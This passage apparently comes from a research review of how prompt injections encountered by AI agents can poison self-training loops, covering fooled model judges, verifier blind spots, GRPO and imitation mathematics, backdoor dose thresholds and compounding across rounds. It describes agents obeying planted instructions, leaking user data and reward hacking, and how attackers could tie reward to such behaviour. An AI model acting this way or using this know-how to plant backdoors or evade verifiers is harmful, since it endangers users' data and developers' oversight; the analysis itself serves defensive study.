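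Asking the right question may not be enough if the attacker supplies an innocent explanation. In Boisvert and colleagues' τ-Bench experiment, the teacher mistook the injected instructions for a compliance requirement. A judge reading that trace would see a request from what appeared to be a company tool and an agent that complied. It could easily make the same mistake, even if the attacker hadn't written anything for the judge.

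### Judges that the attacker's text influences

An attacker can also write text to persuade the judge, if the judge is a model. A model judge has to read at least part of the run, so any attacker's text in that part reaches the judge as well as the agent. Persuasion has no effect on a script that checks a database, because the script doesn't interpret language.

The best measurements of this weakness come from judges that grade short answers rather than agents' runs. Gupta and Joshi report results from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, in which Zhao and colleagues gave judges a symbol or a generic opening phrase instead of an answer. On average, the open-weight models Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 80.6% and 66.8% of these responses. The commercial models GPT-4o and o1 accepted only 14.6% and 6.0%, but Gupta and Joshi add that larger judges are not reliably safer.

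An attacker who tailors text to a particular judge can fool it more often. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study by Li, Wu and Liu in which such text pushed false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Gupta and Joshi call this an upper bound. With more realistic additions, the rates were between 27.5% and 58% for judges based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen or Gemma.

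These rates may not carry over to poisoned traces. The misleading text was in the response itself, while an injection usually sits in a web page or a tool's output, which a judge may treat differently. Some of the models are also old. Still, the rates show that a language model can approve a response that contains nothing worth approving, so a developer should not assume that a judge will resist text that the agent obeyed.

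An attacker may have little need to fool the judge like this, because the simplest way to get a high score is to let the agent do the task well.

### Correct answers with unwanted additions

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested this idea in decentralised training, where several participants each train their own copy of a model and share the work of producing responses. Each participant sends its responses to the others as plain text, scores everything it receives and updates its own model. The attacker could only contribute responses, and could not directly change anyone else's weights or scores.

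The main experiments had four participants, one of them malicious, each with a small Qwen 2.5 model (1.5 billion parameters). Each training step covered 32 problems, with 12 responses to each. A mathematics response earned a reward of 1 if the correct answer appeared in the right place, and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the reward depended on whether the program's output was correct. These narrow checks rarely accept a wrong answer.

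The attacker submitted correct solutions with something unwanted added. Training used GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, and the formula explains why the addition spreads. If the i-th response in a group has reward r_i, and the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Training makes a response more probable if its advantage, A_i, is positive and less probable if A_i is negative. The same A_i applies to every word of the response, so a phrase that contributes nothing to the answer gets as much credit as the calculation that produced the answer.

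Suppose the attacker contributes 3 of the 12 responses to a problem, all correct and all containing the phrase, while the 9 honest responses are wrong. The mean reward is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and each of the attacker's responses has an advantage of 1.73. If 8 of the 9 honest responses are right instead, the advantage of each correct response falls to 0.30, and most of those responses don't contain the phrase. The attacker has the most influence while the honest models are still bad at the task. This fits what Blagoev and colleagues found when they repeated the attacks on models with three billion parameters: most of the attacks took longer to succeed.

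The attack with a fixed phrase was the most effective. Without a defence, within 40 training steps nearly 100% of the honest models' responses contained the phrase. The researchers chose a harmless phrase, but when they tried nonsense words at the start of every sentence, the honest models learned those too.

In another attack, the malicious solutions stated that two and two make five but then continued as though the result were four, so the final answer was still correct. The honest models picked up the false sum at a rate of about 90%. Unlike the attacker, they sometimes used it in the rest of the calculation and got the wrong answer, so their accuracy dropped on questions where the sum came up. A verifier that checks only the final answer penalises those mistakes but keeps rewarding the attacker's examples, because they end in the right answer.

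The programming attack added a code library that the attacker might control. If so, the attacker could make the library harmful after developers had started to use the model. The attack succeeded in a little over half of the honest models' programs. Blagoev and colleagues attribute the lower rate partly to the problems, many of which needed none of the library's functions. The honest models' average reward also fell noticeably during this attack, so a developer might have seen that something was wrong. The last attack taught models to pad their solutions, which more than doubled in length. Nothing in these solutions was false, so they could still pass the check.

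When all participants answered the same problems, the phrase attack failed if the attacker supplied only a very small share of the responses. When each participant chose its own problems and supplied every response to them, the false-sum attack lost little of its effect as the attacker's share fell. Keeping the reference answers secret did not stop the attacks the researchers tried, because the attacker could usually work out the right answer from several attempts by the model.

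Blagoev and colleagues' experiments differ from the hijacking of an agent in several ways. The attacker wrote the responses directly, so no agent had to encounter an injection and follow it. One participant in four is also a much larger share than someone planting text on websites could expect. The unwanted behaviour also appeared in ordinary use, without a trigger. But the scoring error is the same as in the shopping run. The verifier checks only part of the response but rewards all of it.

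### How filtering changes the poisoned share

A developer might still hope that filtering removes a good part of the poison. Whether it does depends on how often hijacked runs pass compared with clean ones. Let a_h be the share of hijacked runs that the verifier accepts and a_c the share of clean runs that it accepts, with q again the share of all runs that are hijacked. Out of N runs, N × q × a_h hijacked runs and N × (1 − q) × a_c clean ones enter the training data. The poisoned share of the accepted data is therefore

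p = q·a_h / (q·a_h + (1 − q)·a_c)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An agent makes 20,000 runs, meets an injection in 2% of them, and obeys it half the time. This gives 200 hijacked runs, so the hijacked share q is 1%. The verifier accepts 60% of the hijacked runs (120) and 40% of the clean ones (7,920), which leaves the developer with 8,040 runs. Filtering has removed 80 hijacked runs but raised their share of the data from 1% to about 1.5%.

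The ratio of poisoned to clean traces makes the effect of the filter clearer:

p / (1 − p) = [q / (1 − q)] × [a_h / a_c]

Filtering multiplies the original ratio by a_h / a_c, which is 1.5 in the example. This increases the proportion of poison whenever a_h is greater than a_c and reduces it whenever a_h is smaller.

Hijacked runs can pass more often than clean ones, even though the agent has extra work to do, because a_h and a_c are averages over different tasks. If the attacker's pages turn up mainly in easy shopping tasks, clean runs of those tasks might pass 70% of the time. Obeying the injection could lower that to 60%, which would still put a_h well above an average of 40% across all tasks. The agent also has to keep working long enough to reach the injection. If it crashes at the second step, it can't obey an instruction on a page it would have opened at the fifth, and it won't finish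 the task either. Such failures lower a_c but are never counted in a_h.

An injection could instead lower a_h to 20% by distracting the agent or using up its steps, which would leave 40 poisoned traces among 7,960, or 0.5%. The verifier would have to reject 96% of the hijacked runs to bring the poisoned share down to about 0.1%. A developer cannot tell which case applies from the false-positive rates in the audits above, because those rates come from ordinary runs and do not estimate a_h.

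A verifier can also have a low average error rate and still accept most hijacked runs. Suppose the verifier in the example makes no mistakes on clean runs, so the 11,880 clean runs it rejects are all genuine failures. A fully informed developer would want to reject those and the 200 hijacked runs, 12,080 in total. The verifier wrongly accepts 120 of these, all of them hijacked. Its false-positive rate is therefore 1%, which would compare well with almost any judge in the table, even though it accepts 60% of the hijacked runs.

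Research on noisy rewards often assumes that errors are spread more evenly. In their basic model, Cai and colleagues assume that a verifier's chance of error does not depend on the response's content, though they say real verifiers can break this assumption. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that a coding model learned nearly as well when random errors reversed the scores of 30% of its groups of attempts. They caution that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots, which an attacker would use. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs, and they found no training studies of verifiers for agents.

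Reviewers checking a sample by hand would miss the poisoned runs if they asked only whether the agent had completed its task. In the example, 98.5% of the accepted runs are good, close to the 99.0% that *CUA-Universe* reports for its judge. A sample of 480 accepted runs, the size of that paper's audit, would contain about seven poisoned runs, and these reviewers would approve all of them.

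## How accepted traces change the weights

In the example above, 120 poisoned traces enter the training data with 7,920 clean ones. What a model learns to do in a situation during fine-tuning depends mostly on the traces that contain that situation, not on an average over all the traces. Very few of the clean traces contain the attacker's text, so although they make up 98.5% of the data, they have little effect on what the model learns to do when it sees that text.

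### Imitation

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning treats every step of every accepted trace as an example to copy. Let h_t be everything the agent has seen and done up to step t, including the latest observation. Training minimises the loss

Loss(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a_t | h_t), summed over all steps of all accepted traces

This is the quantity L from the first section with its sign reversed and each trace split into steps.

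Most steps of a hijacked run are ordinary. The harmful one adds −log π_θ(a† | h†) to the loss, where a† is the attacker's action and h† is a history that includes the attacker's text. If the model gives a† a probability of 1%, this term is 4.6. An ordinary click with a probability of 90% adds only 0.11, so the harmful step adds as much as about 44 such clicks.

Training also pushes harder on the harmful step. A model gives each possible action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If an action is treated as a single choice, the push on the copied action's score is 1 − π_θ, which is 0.99 for a† and 0.10 for the click. Imitation therefore changes the model most on the steps it was least likely to take.

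Only examples of the agent doing something else when the trigger is present push directly against this. Suppose the trigger is present in n + m training steps, and the agent takes the attacker's action in n of them and some other action in m. If π† is the probability of the attacker's action given the trigger, the relevant part of the loss is

−n log π† − m log(1 − π†)

and it is smallest when

π† = n / (n + m)

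Clean traces without the trigger don't appear in this formula. With n = 120 and m = 0, the loss is smallest at π† = 1, whether the developer adds 8,000 clean traces or 8 million.

The filter also removes some evidence against the attacker's action. In the example, the verifier rejected 80 hijacked runs, in which the agent obeyed the attacker and failed the task. Rejection sampling discards these runs, so the model never learns from them that obeying can end in failure. Also, m is usually small because an attacker can choose a trigger that rarely appears elsewhere.

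An exception is a model that imitates its own runs, which should change little in one round unless the verifier accepts obedient runs at a very different rate from the others. The agent in the example obeyed the injection half the time, so it saw the injection and ignored it in another 200 runs. If the verifier accepts 140 of those along with the 120 obedient runs, π† is 120/260, or 46%, slightly below the model's existing 50% rate of obeying. If it accepts only 100, π† is 55%.

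The change can be much larger when the traces come from a source other than the model being trained. A contributor who writes traces by hand can put the attacker's action after the trigger every time, which makes m zero. Training on traces from a teacher that nearly always obeys injections can make a student do the same, even if it seldom obeyed them before. This would fit the environment-poisoning result on τ-Bench, where the rate at which the student obeyed injections rose from 17% to 100%.

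Clean traces may help the attacker. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned WebArena data by hand, they copied existing samples, added the trigger to each copy and replaced the agent's action with a data leak, but kept the originals. The training set therefore contained pairs of samples whose pages differed only in the trigger, one with the normal action and one with a leak. A model trained on such pairs would tend to leak data when the trigger is present and behave normally otherwise.

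Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that this kind of contrast can decide whether a backdoor forms at all. In both language models and an image classifier, a small set of poisoned examples sometimes failed to produce a backdoor alone, but reliably produced one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The researchers used a toy model to explain why. With poisoned examples alone, the bad behaviour could go with the trigger or with anything else the examples share. The clean examples rule out the other explanations. A developer who tries to dilute the poison with more good runs of the same tasks could therefore make the backdoor more reliable.

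### Groups of scored runs

Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. In GRPO, it does so through the advantage A_i, which measures each run's reward against the rest of its group. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the basic update as

Δθ = η × (1/G) × Σ A_i ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x)

Here G is the number of runs in the group, η is the step size, and ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x) is the change to the weights that would make run i more probable.

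Suppose the agent attempts a shopping task eight times and the verifier accepts three runs, one of them hijacked. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or 0.484. Each accepted run has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29, and each rejected run has −0.77. The hijacked run gets the same advantage as the two honest successes, so training reinforces its data transfer as strongly as its purchase.

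The size of the advantage depends on how many other runs succeeded. If the verifier accepts k of the G runs, each accepted run has an advantage of √((G − k)/k).

| Runs accepted, out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted run | Advantage of each rejected run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

A hijacked run that is the only success on a hard task gets seven times the advantage of a hijacked run in a group where seven succeed. If all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the software adds a small constant to avoid dividing by it.) The model learns nothing from such a group, even if several of the runs were hijacked. Gupta and Joshi note that these groups are common even with a correct verifier, and that one variant of the algorithm drops them. Imitation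 would train the model on all eight runs. An attacker whose pages turn up mostly in easy tasks should therefore do better against imitation than against GRPO.

Rejected hijacked runs also change the weights. If one of the five failures in the shopping group was also hijacked, its advantage of −0.77 pushes against the attacker's action and cancels more than half of the 1.29 pushing toward it. So over many groups, reinforcement learning strengthens obedience to the attacker only if obedient runs do better than the runs they are compared with.

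### Random errors and blind spots

Several studies have found that reinforcement learning still works well when the verifier makes mistakes, but this holds mainly for random mistakes.

Rad and colleagues sort a model's responses into good and bad ones, and describe the verifier by

J = TPR − FPR

The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of good responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of bad responses that it accepts. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that accepts good and bad responses equally often has J = 0. In a simplified model of GRPO, the probability b of a bad response changes at the rate

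db/dt = −η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction. Bad responses die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative, while at J = 0 training has no systematic effect. A verifier with J = 0.5 should need roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one but end up in the same place. Noise, in the phrase that Rad and colleagues use, affects the rate of learning and not its fate.

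In one test, researchers trained a Qwen model with three billion parameters on 10,239 Python problems while flipping correct scores at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of held-out problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
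| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results changed sharply at J = 0. Training with a verifier slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, but the model still improved somewhat with one that accepted 70% of wrong programs. The experiment gives weaker support to the claim about the final outcome of training, because every run stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say where those runs would have ended.

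Plesner and colleagues examined more closely how much noise training can tolerate. They trained a Qwen model with eight billion parameters on 374 short programming problems and evaluated it on 90 others using the correct tests. Without noise, it scored 0.890, roughly the share of unit tests passed. When they reversed all the scores in a randomly chosen 20% of groups, its score fell by an average of less than one percentage point. The drop was 1.4 points at 25% noise, 2.0 at 30%, and substantial from 40%. These figures are rough because there were so few test problems and training runs. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

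Reversing every score in a group is also an unusually mild form of noise. It reverses every advantage, so if it happens with probability ν, the average push is (1 − 2ν) times the correct one. At 30% noise, training still moves in the right direction on average, at 40% of full strength. Reversing the scores of individual runs did more damage. At 10% noise, the best score was 0.864 with individual reversals and 0.891 with whole-group reversals, compared with 0.900 for clean training, though the 0.864 comes from only two training runs.

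In these experiments, the software draws new verifier errors each time a problem comes up. A wrong program that passes once will probably fail the next time, so no habit earns a reward consistently enough for the model to learn it. Plesner and colleagues did not model persistent blind spots, which could let the same habit earn a reward repeatedly. For example, a verifier that doesn't check for data sent to outside servers will miss the transfer in every run.

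The equation from *Rate or Fate?* can show the difference. Take only the runs that meet an injection, and sort them by whether the agent obeyed it instead of by whether the response was good. Let a_r be the share of the runs that resisted the injection and passed the verifier, out of all that resisted. The same algebra then gives the change in the compliance rate c:

dc/dt = η × ((a_h − a_r)/σ) × c²(1 − c)²

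The effect of training on obedience doesn't depend on the verifier's overall J. In the running example, the verifier accepts every good run and about 1% of the others, so J is 0.99, which is almost perfect. But it accepts 60% of hijacked runs (a_h), and the effect on obedience depends on how often it accepts runs that resist the injection (a_r). Training discourages obedience if resisting runs pass 70% of the time and encourages it if they pass only 50% of the time. If they also pass 60% of the time, training has no systematic effect, although c can still wander by chance because each group is small. Random noise shrinks the gap between a_h and a_r but can't reverse it unless the verifier is worse than chance.

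Boisvert and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning on outcomes would be unlikely to remove a backdoor and might strengthen it. The equation supports the first claim, provided that obeying the attacker doesn't affect the task. It supports the second only if the attacker's action is correlated with a higher pass rate.

Reinforcement learning is also slow to change rare behaviour. The factor c²(1 − c)² is more than 600 times smaller at c = 1% than at c = 50%, and it is zero if the model never obeys. The algorithm can reward only what the model does, whereas imitation can teach a student an action it has never taken. The equation treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so a habit it learns on one page may carry over to others.

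The results are less reassuring when errors are less random than coin flips. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. Training with a judge of about 30 billion parameters reached a score of 0.871. With a judge of four billion, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, even as the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct outputs, but a larger share of what the smaller one accepted was wrong. Each result comes from a single training run, and the experiment doesn't show which mistakes caused the decline.

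Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums with several decimal numbers and a verifier that was perfect apart from the errors they added. When the errors were random, or the verifier rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model learned more slowly but reached a similar level. Wrongly accepting certain responses did lasting damage. In one version, the verifier accepted any answer close to the right one. After about 50 steps it was accepting nearly everything, so there were almost no differences within groups to learn from, and progress stalled.

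In another version, the verifier gave full marks to any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was a polite opening, the model learned to use it, kept mostly sound reasoning and levelled off at 64.3% accuracy, according to figures that Gupta and Joshi collect. When the word was the name of a programming language, the model began to write imitation code with made-up output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. The outcome depended on how often the model already used the word and how much reward came with it. The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome, and accuracy could collapse even when that rate was very low. A word that earned the false reward only half the time did not become common.

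None of this involved an attacker. An important difference from a hijacked run is that the chosen word earned the reward by itself, while a data leak earns nothing unless the agent also does the task. Persistent errors also don't always hurt accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhang in which leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points while accuracy on other problems hardly changed. But an accuracy score wouldn't show whether an agent had leaked data.

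An attacker can get around this difference by tying the reward to the unwanted behaviour. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Backdoors in RLVR* without changing the verifier. They added training prompts that combined a checkable problem with a harmful request, arranged so that a model that refused the request would stop before solving the problem. Refusals earned nothing, while responses that complied could go on to give the correct answer and earn the reward. In the notation above, this makes a_h larger than a_r. Although the verifier scored every answer accurately, training steadily made harmful responses more common when the trigger was present.

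### How many poisoned traces it takes

The formula π† = n/(n + m) describes where imitation would end up if it ran to completion, but not how many examples a real training run needs to get there. Boisvert and colleagues measured this by adding different numbers of handmade poisoned samples to clean data.

| Benchmark | Poisoned samples | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
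| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |
| τ-Bench | 200 | 5% | 99.7% |
| WebArena | 225 | 0.5% | lowest number with any success |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

On τ-Bench, 20 more samples took the attack from almost never working to almost always working. This may be partly because the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent sent the data to the attacker's chosen address, which requires getting a whole tool call right. If that call takes 30 tokens, a model that gets each token right 90% of the time completes it in only 4% of attempts, while a model that gets each one right 99% of the time completes it in 74%. A fairly small improvement in what the model has learned can therefore greatly increase the attack's success rate. If this explanation is right, a developer who tests for the backdoor and finds nothing may be only a few traces away from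 a working one.

The threshold depends partly on the trigger, so developers can't rely on a fixed number. On WebArena, with 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger made of ordinary descriptive text succeeded 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking string of the same length. Poisoning 25% of the data raised the random string's success rate to 59.0%, but the agent's task success rate fell from 21.6% to 11.4%, which a developer would be much more likely to notice.

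With 200 poisoned samples on τ-Bench, the attack success rate was 47% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and about 99.7% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The larger models also did better on the normal tasks, with completion rates ranging from 33% for the smallest model to 52% for the largest. Models that learn good behaviour more readily from examples may also learn bad behaviour more readily, although four models from one family are limited evidence.

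On both benchmarks, the environment-poisoning experiments produced more than enough poisoned samples to pass the thresholds in the table. The comparison is only approximate, because those samples contained an injection and the handmade ones didn't.

Guo and colleagues needed about 200 poisoned prompts for reinforcement learning. They mixed these with about 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 coding problems, for an average poison rate of about 2%. On the mathematics data, the rate of harmful responses to triggered requests rose from 13.9% to 67.1% for a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, and from 9.0% to 75.7% for a Llama model with eight billion. Ordinary performance was unaffected, with the Qwen model scoring 65.0 on general benchmarks after poisoned training and 64.7 after clean training.

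About 50 poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning had a similar effect to 200 poisoned prompts in reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning looks roughly four times as efficient for the attacker. The real difference is probably larger, because in reinforcement learning the model answered each prompt eight times in each of five passes through the data, so 200 prompts led to 8,000 scored responses. However, the backdoor from reinforcement learning carried over better to new kinds of harmful request. With 200 poisoned samples and a three-billion-parameter model, it worked on 81.9% of unfamiliar tests, compared with 38.9% for the backdoor from fine-tuning.

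The attacker in this study wrote training prompts, which gives more control than planting text on a web page would. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their long trigger is easier to detect and that their method is limited to getting round a model's refusals. The experiment shows that a backdoor can form under an accurate verifier, but it doesn't show that hijacked agent runs would create one at the same dose.

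Guo and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data and found that the attack worked about equally well as long as the number of poisoned prompts stayed the same. Souly and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in 2025 for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in their experiments, 250 malicious documents were enough to install a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 generally were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training data. Souly and colleagues also found that the number needed stayed nearly constant in fine-tuning.

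This result undermines the idea that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, but its scope is narrow. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is much simpler than finding a customer's details and sending them to a particular server. According to the summary, the largest model tested was also much smaller than frontier models.

The later paper *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tried to plant a payload more useful than gibberish in models that write shell commands. One test used a poison rate of 0.1%, more than 600 times the share in the gibberish experiment. Even so, a model with 0.6 billion parameters produced the payload in only 3.1% of triggered attempts after pretraining and 1.3% after reinforcement learning. Models trained on clean data never produced it. This was one small model and one kind of test, but it suggests that a useful payload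 can need far more poison than gibberish does.

Fine-tuning seems to need much less poison. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the training set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of these refusals, about 90 examples, made attacks succeed more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present. The amount needed may also change during training. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on both its size and how far training has progressed.

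Boisvert and colleagues found that the attack first had some effect at 80 poisoned samples on τ-Bench and 225 on WebArena, whose dataset was about 11 times as large. Neither the number of poisoned samples needed nor their share of the dataset was constant, since WebArena took nearly three times the number but only a quarter of the share. The benchmarks also differ in what counts as a sample, which is a whole run in τ-Bench and a single step in WebArena.

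For a self-training loop, it matters a good deal whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned traces or on their share of the data. The running example has 120 poisoned traces, which is above the 100 that worked on τ-Bench, but they make up 1.5% of the data, which is below the 2.5% that worked. If an attacker uploads a fixed number of bad files, their share shrinks as the developer collects more data. If the attacker instead plants text where agents will read it, the share doesn't shrink, because the number of hijacked runs grows with the total number of runs. Ten times as many runs under the same conditions would produce 1,200 poisoned traces, still 1.5% of the data. Collecting more data would therefore give no protection if the attack depends on the share, and would make the attack easier if it depends on the number.

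These thresholds may still overstate the danger to a model that trains on its own runs. In the handmade data, the attacker's action followed the trigger every time. But an agent that sometimes ignores an injection and finishes its task also produces accepted traces that train it to ignore the injection. None of these dose experiments measured how many poisoned traces it would take to outweigh those clean ones.

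## What happens over repeated rounds of training

In a self-training loop, the next version of the model learns from a mixture of runs that followed the injection and runs that resisted it. When that version meets the attacker's text again, it produces a new mixture, which is used to train the version after it. Compliance grows over these rounds only if runs that follow the injection pass the verifier more often than runs that resist it. Whether a few hijacked runs become a great many in a month therefore depends mostly on the verifier, although a common claim is that the loop amplifies poison by itself.

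### Compliance from one round to the next

Take only the runs that meet an injection. As before, c is the compliance rate, and a_h and a_r are the acceptance rates of obedient and resisting runs. (A resisting run is a clean run, so a_r equals a_c if these runs pass as often as other clean ones.) Suppose the developer uses rejection-sampling fine-tuning and trains until the model copies the accepted mixture exactly. The next version's compliance rate is then

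c(t+1) = c(t)·a_h / (c(t)·a_h + (1 − c(t))·a_r)

where t counts the rounds. The pattern is easier to see in the odds of compliance:

c(t+1) / (1 − c(t+1)) = [a_h / a_r] × [c(t) / (1 − c(t))]

Each round multiplies the odds by a_h / a_r, so t rounds multiply them by (a_h / a_r)^t. A single pass through a filter changes the proportion of poison in a batch by a similar ratio, but only once. Biologists use the same equation for two variants of a gene when one leaves more offspring than the other.

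The τ-Bench students of Boisvert and colleagues obeyed the injected text 17% of the time before fine-tuning, which makes a convenient starting point.

| Round | Compliance if a_h = 0.6, a_r = 0.4 | Compliance if a_h = a_r | Compliance if a_h = 0.4, a_r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 1 | 24% | 17% | 12% |
| 2 | 32% | 17% | 8% |
| 4 | 51% | 17% | 4% |
| 7 | 78% | 17% | 1% |
| 10 | 92% | 17% | 0.4% |

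A smaller advantage gives the same result more slowly. If obedient runs pass 42% of the time and resisting runs 40%, compliance takes 33 rounds to reach 50%. That would take about a week at Cursor's pace of one cycle every five hours, although each Cursor update probably changes the model much less than this calculation assumes.

The 60% and 40% in the first column come from the earlier filtering example, but that 40% was an average over all clean runs. Resisting runs come from the same easy shopping tasks as the hijacked runs, and clean runs passed those tasks 70% of the time. So a_r should be 0.7, and the odds of compliance shrink by a seventh each round. Filtering can therefore raise the poisoned share of a batch while repeated training teaches the model to resist. A developer who looked only at the poisoned share of one batch would wrongly conclude that the model was becoming more compliant.

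An agent that obeys an injection takes on extra work and usually gets nothing for it, so a_h is probably equal to a_r or slightly below it. But an attacker may be able to make obedience a condition of finishing the task, roughly as Guo and colleagues did with their poisoned prompts, or write text that sways a model judge. The developer's definition of success can also help the attacker. A verifier that checks only completion rejects a run in which the agent notices something suspicious and stops to ask the user, but passes one in which the agent obeys the injection and finishes the task. If many resisting runs end with the agent stopping to ask, the developer is training the model to be less cautious.

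The equation from *Rate or Fate?* gives the same condition for reinforcement learning. Blagoev and colleagues' decentralised-training experiment is consistent with this condition, since the attacker's phrase spread while responses containing it earned the reward more often than other responses. However, the attacker added new examples at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that the phrase would have spread from a single early batch.

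### Why exposure limits the poison

The share of runs that contain an injection limits how much of the training data can be poisoned. If 2% of runs contain one, at most 2% can be hijacked, even if the model always complies. If 60% of hijacked runs and 40% of all others are accepted for training, the poisoned share of the training data would rise from about 0.5% at 17% compliance to a maximum of 3.0% at 100% compliance. That may be more than enough for a working backdoor, but the rest of the data would still be clean.

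This limit disappears if the behaviour spreads to inputs without an injection. If an agent that obeyed every injection also leaked data in a tenth of its other runs, nearly 12% of all its runs would count as hijacked. Some spread is plausible. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, by Lin and colleagues, cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model that learned to cheat on its rewards also began to misbehave in other ways. But such a spread would also make the poisoning easier to catch.

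A developer could cause the spread by accident. Suppose the developer's software strips hidden page elements from traces before training but leaves the agent's actions unchanged. A poisoned trace now shows the agent reading an ordinary page and sending the user's data to an outside server. Clean runs on similar pages previously had little effect on what the model learned about the injection, but now they directly counteract the poisoned ones. In the running example, with 120 poisoned traces among 8,040, a model that couldn't tell the two kinds of page apart would learn to leak data about 1.5% of the time. That rate is low, but it applies to every page, even those without the attacker's text.

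Exposure can also rise because agents write text that other agents read. Lin and colleagues cite *ClawWorm*, in which a self-spreading attack passed from one agent to another in 64.5% of 1,800 trials. If an agent in a self-training loop copied the attacker's text into a public repository or a shared document, agents in later runs would be more likely to read it, even if the attacker did nothing further.

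### What the calculation leaves out

The table ignores random variation in the shares, but a small loop might collect only 20 accepted runs per round that encountered the injection. With equal acceptance rates and compliance at 17%, chance alone would typically move the compliance rate by about eight percentage points in one round. If the model copied each batch exactly, compliance would drift randomly until it reached 0% or 100%, after about 20 rounds on average, and then stay there. It would have a 17% chance of ending at 100%. The flat column therefore shows an average over many loops and poorly predicts what happens in any one of them. With thousands of such runs per round, this drift would be far slower.

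Training and sampling can also sharpen a model's habits by making its more likely actions even more likely. Suppose each round raises the odds of compliance to the power of 1.4 before the filter acts, and the verifier favours obedience by 60% to 40%. Compliance then falls if it starts below about 27% and rises if it starts above that. From 17%, it drops to 14% in the first round, even though obedient runs pass more often. Sharpening therefore protects a model from an unwanted habit while it is rare, but makes the habit harder to remove once it is common.

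A compliant teacher can put a student on the wrong side of that line before the student starts learning from its own runs. After one round of training on its teacher's traces, the τ-Bench student obeyed the injection in every test. Suppose its true compliance rate was 99%, and that the verifier then accepted 60% of the runs that resisted the injection and 40% of those that obeyed it. Without any sharpening, the loop would need 12 rounds to bring compliance below half. If the true rate were exactly 100%, the verifier would have no resisting runs to accept, and compliance would never fall.

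The acceptance rates can change too. Some developers use the model in training as its own judge, or retrain the judge along with it. A model that has learned to treat a planted instruction as a company requirement may start to grade runs by the same standard, and a_h then rises along with c. Lin and colleagues call this circularity self-reward manipulation, and say that giving less weight to uncertain rewards reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They report no measurements of it under attack. Retraining the judge should instead lower a_h if reviewers find some hijacked runs and add them to its training data as failures.

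### The argument that loops make poison permanent

Lin and colleagues are much more pessimistic about these loops. They argue that once a hijacked run has changed the weights, the changed model produces more runs of the same kind, and the behaviour may spread to other situations. They say the loop turns "every transient adversarial signal" into a permanent change, no matter how crude the attack is.

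This argument is partly persuasive. Many protections for fine-tuning do assume one round of training on a fixed dataset. A developer can clean this month's data and retrain, but if the attacker's page is still online, the model will encounter it again in next month's runs. This is why exposure doesn't fall to zero after the first round in the calculation above.

The word "every" is too strong, though, because training doesn't reinforce a run that the verifier rejects, and an accepted run tends to keep reinforcing itself only if obedience helps runs pass. Lin and colleagues seem to recognise this elsewhere in the survey, where they write that selection strengthens a backdoor that gives the model even a slight advantage in evaluation. This is the condition a_h > a_r, which has to be justified separately in each case.

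They also calculate that losing 1% of safety compliance per generation compounds to a loss of 40% after 50 generations. The arithmetic is right, but they assume that every generation loses another 1%, which is the claim in dispute.

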